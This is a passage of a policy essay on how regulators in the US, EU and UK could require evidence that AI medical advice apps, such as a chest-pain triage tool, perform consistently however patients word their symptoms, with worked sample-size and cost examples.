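- Independent clinicians regularly review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- Software looks for drift, a gradual change in the inputs, the data environment or the device's performance.

Repeating the benchmark tests is the most direct way to monitor sensitivity to wording, because the tester can word the same case in several ways. A clinician who reviews a real patient's message can see whether the answer is wrong, but not whether different wording would have produced a better one.

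A random sample can also miss problems in small groups. Suppose 2% of messages are in a certain dialect and the device gives dangerous advice on 5% of those. If clinicians review 500 messages a month, about 10 will be in the dialect, and the chance that none of the 10 shows the problem is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Clinicians could review more messages from the group, but only if the manufacturer can identify them.

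Many manufacturers will use another company's language model, which that company can update. FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to these updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give FDA confidential files containing, for example, test results for subgroups and commitments to announce updates. Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to test its own device.

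### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has binding requirements that are relevant to how users word their questions. Software must perform repeatably and reliably for its intended purpose, and manufacturers must develop and validate it according to the state of the art. They must also consider the knowledge, experience and education of the intended users.

Annex I further requires that devices used by laypeople work properly given those users' skills and the variation reasonably expected in their technique and surroundings. The regulation doesn't specify whether "technique" includes phrasing, but patients operate a chatbot by typing or speaking. Misspellings, everyday terms and missing details are also easy to anticipate, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that they fall outside its duty.

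Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is generally at least class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause, so an app that advises people with chest pain could be in the highest class. The manufacturer also needs clinical evidence to support the software's intended purpose and must keep collecting information after release. A notified body could use these requirements to ask how the software handles differently worded questions, but they don't prescribe a test.

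The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lives. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

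Article 15 doesn't mention paraphrases, dialects or literacy. The words "error" and "inconsistency" fit a message with typing errors or contradictory details fairly well, but they less obviously fit a clear message in everyday words. Even so, a system that changed its diagnosis because of the everyday wording would arguably not be robust.

Manufacturers will also have to state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't specify whose wording the measurement must use. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring data that take account of the setting where people will use the system, including its geographical, behavioural and functional features. On a reasonable reading, exam vignettes alone would not meet this requirement for an app used by patients.

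These parts of the AI Act don't yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. Manufacturers already have duties to lay users under the Medical Device Regulation.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the binding rules are the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU law. They require manufacturers to validate medical software according to the state of the art and to design devices with users' knowledge, experience, education and training in mind. They don't mention how questions are worded. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had more detailed duties to monitor devices after release and report serious incidents.

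The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates these devices, set up a National Commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. The commission's report of 10 September 2026 covers staged authorisation and continuing monitoring. Its recommendations don't bind manufacturers unless the government or the MHRA puts them into effect.

Under staged authorisation, a regulator allows limited use first and permits wider use as evidence accumulates. This could help with testing wording, because the first users would supply real messages that a manufacturer could not have collected beforehand. But the first users would have to resemble the later ones. If an advice tool started with clinicians at three hospitals, a year of good results would show how it handles clinicians' shorthand but provide little evidence about how it handles messages from patients at home.

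Monitoring could then compare results between registers as each new group starts to use the device. People who give up after one confusing reply, or never manage to describe their problem, may leave only a short conversation that looks harmless. The manufacturer or the health service would have to contact some of them, or link the conversations to later medical records, to find out what happened to them.

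## What should an approval require of a claim that wording does not matter?

An approval should require the manufacturer to state its robustness claim precisely enough that a test could disprove it, and then to show that the finished device passes that test. "Works however patients describe their symptoms" is too vague because it leaves open which patients are covered, what counts as working, and how large a drop in performance would count as failure.

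Nobody can test every possible message. FDA wrote in its August paper that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). But the messages that adults with chest pain type into one app are a much smaller set, and a manufacturer that specifies this set can sample from it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that passing scores should come from a device's design inputs, which are the written requirements it has to meet. It also notes that FDA's paper doesn't discuss how to write these requirements for generative AI. A precise robustness claim could be one such requirement.

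### A weak claim and a strong claim for the same app

Imagine an app that advises adults at home about chest pain. It asks questions, then tells the person to call an ambulance, see a doctor today, see one this week, or stay at home. The manufacturer could make a weak claim:

"The app gives accurate results regardless of how users phrase their symptoms."

Or it could make a strong one:

"Version 3.2 of the app converses with US adults who type in English or Spanish. When patients describe an emergency in their own words, the app underestimates its urgency at most 2 percentage points more often than it does for the same facts in standard wording. When patients without an emergency use their own words, the app sends them to hospital at most 5 percentage points more often than it does for standard wording. Both limits hold separately for English speakers under 65, English speakers over 65, Spanish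 speakers, and people who have difficulty writing."

The strong claim sounds more ambitious, but it covers far less, which is why a manufacturer can test it.

| Part of the claim | Strong claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users and languages | US adults, English or Spanish | Test users from this population, and Spanish messages by Spanish speakers, not translations |
| Range of wordings | Typed conversation in the patient's own words | A count of messages with misspellings, everyday terms, leading questions and missing facts |
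| Source of the wordings | Patients who did not yet know their diagnosis | Their unedited opening messages, with actors who then answer the app's questions |
| Outcome | Urgency of the advice | Doctors' decisions on the right urgency, made before the test |
| Margin | 2 points for missed emergencies, 5 for needless trips | A clinical reason for each limit, and enough cases |
| Worst-served group | Each of four groups passes | Enough cases in every group |
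| Version | 3.2 | A record of the model, instructions and settings |

Taken literally, the weak claim covers every language and every user, so no test could support it. In practice, the manufacturer might submit 400 exam vignettes and a language model's paraphrases of them. Suppose the app names the right diagnosis for 95% of both sets and gets 16 vignettes right in only one of the two wordings. The 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would then run from about −1.6 to +1.6 percentage points. If the manufacturer had set a margin of 2 points before the test, this result would support a much narrower claim, that AI paraphrasing of complete English vignettes changes the app's diagnostic accuracy by less than 2 points. A regulator could accept that claim, but the test provides very little evidence about how the app converses with frightened people.

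The strong claim limits errors in both directions, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked FDA to consider both kinds of error in its comments on the August paper. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports FDA's concern that unnecessary referrals also cause anxiety and can make people trust the advice less over time.

Percentages alone make the margins hard to judge. If 10,000 people use the app and 500 of them have an emergency, the 2-point limit allows

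500 × 2% = 10

additional missed emergencies, and the 5-point limit allows

9,500 × 5% = 475

additional needless trips. Doctors and patients can discuss whether those numbers are acceptable. I would expect many to find 10 too high for an app that people could do without, and a stricter limit would need more cases.

A single margin for all users can also hide serious harm to some of them. Suppose the patients' wording adds 0.5 points to missed emergencies for nine-tenths of users and 12 points for the remaining tenth. The average is

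0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.65 points,

so the app passes the 2-point limit although it misses 12 more of every 100 emergencies in the smaller group. Requiring each group to pass prevents this, but only for groups that the manufacturer names. Five age bands, four levels of literacy and six dialects would already make 120 combinations. A regulator can realistically ask for a handful of groups, chosen before the test because their wording differs most from standard wording, and require the label to state who was not in the test.

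### Paraphrase tests before approval

FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments and interviews discussed here are about generative AI devices in general, so applying them to wording is an inference.

The best argument for testing paraphrases before approval is that a test can include hundreds of heart attack cases without endangering anyone. Unlike monitoring after approval, it can also show how the AI would have responded if the same patient had used other words.

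The Chamber of Commerce, whose many members include device manufacturers and model developers, supports rigorous evaluation focused on "demonstrated performance, reliability, limitations, and safety under defined intended-use conditions" rather than general competency. It also wants evaluation to identify "where a system performs reliably" and "where it does not". For the chest pain app, separate results for each group and register would show this well. The Chamber also wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the methods. That is reasonable for the technical details, but a manufacturer benefits when the test paraphrases are easy, so someone else should choose them.

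Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the companies that make these devices to be responsible for their safety and performance. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for tests of wording, since a clinic can hardly run thousands of test conversations on every product it buys. But clinics know how their own patients talk, so they would be a good source of test messages.

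#### The cost for small firms

Suppose the urgency is adequate in only one of the two wordings for 5% of emergencies, and unnecessarily high in only one of them for 10% of other cases. If wording has no overall effect, a one-sided version of the earlier sample-size formula gives about 1,100 emergencies and 350 other cases per group for a 90% chance of meeting each limit. Four groups need 5,800 cases. At an invented price of $40 for an actor's conversation and its review, that comes to

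5,800 × $40 = $232,000,

before any repeats. A large manufacturer could easily pay this, but a firm with ten employees might not.

Before the August paper, the CTA, the trade association for consumer technology, had urged FDA to "avoid burdensome regulatory mandates". But unclear requirements also burden companies. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies stick to products outside FDA's rules until the agency clarifies what it needs, because "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." A published requirement would at least let a firm work out what its test would cost.

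A small firm could also start with a narrower claim, testing one group for about $58,000 in this example and adding others as it grew. But every firm might start with the same group, probably younger English speakers, and few might ever pay to test the rest. Public money for a shared collection of wordings from the other groups would reduce this risk. It would also be fairer than exempting small firms from the test, because their patients face the same danger as those of large firms.

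#### Training on the test

If regulators publish a set of paraphrases, manufacturers will train their systems on it. This isn't necessarily bad, because in the RetiJev experiment, training on paraphrases also made a small model more accurate on notes by a writer whose work was not in its training data. Training is a problem when the improvement doesn't carry over to new wordings.

A tester can check this claim by collecting new messages from the same kinds of patients. If the app gets 98% of published wordings right and 90% of equally difficult new ones, 90% is the better estimate for the claim. The new messages should stay secret until the test, but the test reveals them to the manufacturer, and to the model's developer if the model runs on the developer's computers. So an independent tester would need a steady supply of new messages and could use each one for only one official test of a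 product. Afterwards, the tester could publish the messages for others to train on.

### Studies with real users

The best argument for relying on user studies is that some failures occur only when a person uses the device. In the UK experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public did far worse with a chatbot than the chatbot did alone, and tests with simulated patients did not predict how people failed. A manufacturer could test ten thousand paraphrases without learning that people stop reading before they reach the app's most important question.

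But measuring missed emergencies in a study with real users would take a very long time. If one in 20 users with chest pain has an emergency, the study needs 22,000 of these users to find 1,100 emergencies. Somebody also has to intervene whenever the app gives dangerous advice. A few hundred people are enough for other outcomes. With 400 participants, for example, the manufacturer could estimate what share mention a decisive fact, to within about 5 percentage points, and check whether participants understand what the app tells them to do.

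The Chamber of Commerce asked FDA for examples of when shadow deployment provides reliable enough evidence. The chest pain app could be tested this way on a nurse-run chat service. The nurse would reply to the patient as usual, while the app privately recommended a level of urgency from the same messages. The manufacturer would get naturally worded messages and a nurse's judgement to compare with the app's. The study wouldn't show how patients respond to the app's own questions, but the manufacturer could use the patients' opening messages in the paraphrase test. For an app that handles emergencies, an approval should require both kinds of study, because they work best together.

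#### Clinicians react to wording too

Doctors and medical students also changed some of their decisions in the experiments described earlier. A manufacturer could object that regulators would hold its app to a standard that human professionals don't meet.

The regulator can compare the app with nurses by giving nurses the same cases in the same wordings. Suppose the patients' wording raises the share of emergencies missed by 3 percentage points for nurses and 4 for the app. Both would fail the 2-point limit, so the manufacturer could not claim that wording doesn't matter. It could claim that wording affects the app roughly as much as it affects nurses, and a regulator might accept this if the app misses few emergencies overall.

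There is also a reason to be stricter with software than with nurses. A patient whom one nurse misunderstands may do better with the next, but every copy of the app has the same weakness, so the patient will probably get similar advice on a second try.

### Lighter evidence first, closer monitoring afterwards

Testing takes time, and people can come to harm while they wait for a useful tool. ATA Action, the advocacy affiliate of the American Telemedicine Association, wants FDA to compare a device with the care a patient would realistically get without it. In rural and low-income areas, that can mean a wait of several months or no care at all, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). By this standard, an app whose answers vary somewhat with wording could still do much more good than harm.

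The argument is strong for conditions where people wait months for an appointment. It is weaker for chest pain, because most Americans can call an ambulance even where doctors are scarce, and false reassurance from an app could stop them from calling. But without a medical app, many people would ask a general-purpose chatbot that no regulator has tested. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. If regulators demand a lot from medical apps and nothing from chatbots, some patients may end up using the chatbots, which are less tested.

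The comparison with realistic care also has to be made for each group. Suppose that without the app, 30 of every 100 people with a heart attack wait too long at home. With it, the figure falls to 15 for the nine-tenths of users whose wording it handles well, but rises to 40 for the rest. The average is

0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 40 = 17.5,

a large improvement, yet the app makes one-tenth of its users worse off. This supports early approval for people whose wording the manufacturer has tested, not for everyone. The people with the least access to doctors may also be the ones whose wording is missing from the tests, so the groups that ATA Action wants to help could benefit least from a general approval.

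FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after approval to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness. In practice, Lenz writes, the agency's device centre has been "reluctant to adopt this trade-off".

Accepting less evidence before approval makes sense only if monitoring becomes stricter, and device makers have opposed new monitoring requirements. When FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, patients wanted stronger reporting after release and medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, MedTech Dive reported. Device companies asked FDA to use its existing rules. So did groups including AdvaMed, a trade association for device manufacturers, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. AdvaMed had also argued that FDA's existing powers were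 sufficient for generative AI, both before and after approval, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). These comments came before the August paper, so they don't show what AdvaMed thinks of FDA's newer ideas.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be". She considers vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, but in her experience this doesn't always happen.

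Even good monitoring can take too long to detect a problem. Suppose the app has 10,000 conversations a month, 2% of them in a dialect that nobody tested, and one in 20 of those concerns an emergency. That makes 10 emergencies a month. If the app misses 15% of them, compared with 5% for other users, the manufacturer needs data on about 70 emergencies to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that data takes seven months, during which the app misses about seven more emergencies than it would at the 5% rate. This calculation assumes that the manufacturer finds out what happened to every user. A paraphrase test could detect the same problem before release.

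Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing when a mistake can kill. It is more reasonable for an app that recommends creams for mild rashes, because mistakes do less damage and users can more easily report them.

### Limits on who may use the tool or how they enter facts

A manufacturer can also make its claim easier to support by narrowing the range of wordings the app receives. If the app has people choose "pressure", "burning" or "stabbing" from a list, their spelling and grammar no longer matter. If only nurses may use it, the manufacturer can test nurses' shorthand and leave out most of the ways patients write. These limits cost little and take effect immediately, so they are attractive while evidence is scarce.

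But a list leaves the patient to decide whether a "tight band" counts as pressure. It can also leave out something important. The fixed form in the study by Singh and colleagues lost more than a quarter of the clinical facts in patients' accounts and lowered accuracy. A form meant to remove the effect of wording therefore needs its own test with patients, including a comparison with free text.

The Chamber of Commerce opposes treating a function as riskier just because its user is a patient. It argues that what matters is whether an output is "subject to adequate safeguards before it influences a clinical decision". A tool that prepares information for a later appointment has such a safeguard, because a doctor will discuss the information with the patient. The chest pain app has none, because the person acts on its advice alone, perhaps within minutes. The Chamber's criterion therefore supports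 strict requirements for this app, though not for every app that patients use.

The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories could lead manufacturers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". A limit on users could have this effect if a company labelled its app "for nurses" to avoid a test of patients' wording, then let anyone download it. A regulator that accepts such a limit should require the product to enforce it, for instance with a login from a healthcare organisation.

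Permanent limits by language or dialect are harder to justify. They protect people from an app that may misunderstand them, but also deny them its benefits. An approval could make the limits temporary by setting a date for the missing tests.

### When the underlying model changes

An approval should make the robustness claim lapse whenever the model, its instructions or its settings change, and require the manufacturer to repeat the tests before making the claim again. Test results for one version don't automatically apply to the next, and an update that improves a model in one way can make it worse for some users. For example, the retrained MedGemma that changed its answers least often on American X-rays was much less accurate than the original on Spanish ones.

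Lenz explains that under current US quality rules, a design change after release triggers new verification, but a generative AI device's performance may drift without any distinct change. Hall Render advises manufacturers that depend on another company's model to review their contracts for version control and notice of updates. For a device that handles emergencies, the contract should let the manufacturer keep the old version running until the new one has passed testing.

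Repeating the actors' conversations after every update would be expensive, and the manufacturer can't simply replay their old answers because the new version may ask different questions. The manufacturer could instead test both versions in conversations with simulated patients, and bring back the actors if the results differ by more than an amount fixed in advance. It would first have to show that the simulated patients reproduce the actors' results on the old version, including in the worst-served group. It would still need occasional new conversations with people, in case the simulated patients miss a problem that only the new version has.

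A predetermined change control plan like UpDoc's could cover some updates, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI may be difficult to specify fully beforehand. For wording, the plan could specify the test instead of the change, and allow any new model that stays within the original margins for each group on new messages. But adding a language to a conversational device extends the claim to people who took no part in the original test, so it should require messages from people who speak that language, even if every software test passes.

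### People whose wording nobody tested

Even after a broad test, some users will write in ways it did not include. The manufacturer could compare incoming messages with the test messages and flag those that differ most. The app could then ask the person to confirm the important facts, or connect them to a nurse. This safeguard also needs testing. The error detectors described earlier became less reliable when the wording changed, so a tool for detecting unfamiliar wording may miss the people it is meant to find. Flagged users might also face longer waits.

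Flagging unfamiliar wording also helps with follow-up, because a random sample contains few people from small groups. If the manufacturer reserves half of its follow-up calls for users with unfamiliar wording, it may reach many more of them. It can ask what they did after the conversation and whether they later needed emergency care, and doctors can judge whether the app's advice was right. Anyone who calculates an overall error rate from these calls has to weight the results, because the sample deliberately overrepresents unusual messages.

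Because some people will not answer and others may have died, the manufacturer also needs hospital records, with the patients' consent or another legal basis. Provider groups want developers to be responsible for performance, but developers can't take full responsibility unless hospitals help them find out what happened to their users. An approval could require the manufacturer, before release, to arrange this access and agree on the number of missed emergencies at which it will restrict the app. Otherwise, it would have to negotiate for the records after the first reports of harm, while people continue to use the app.
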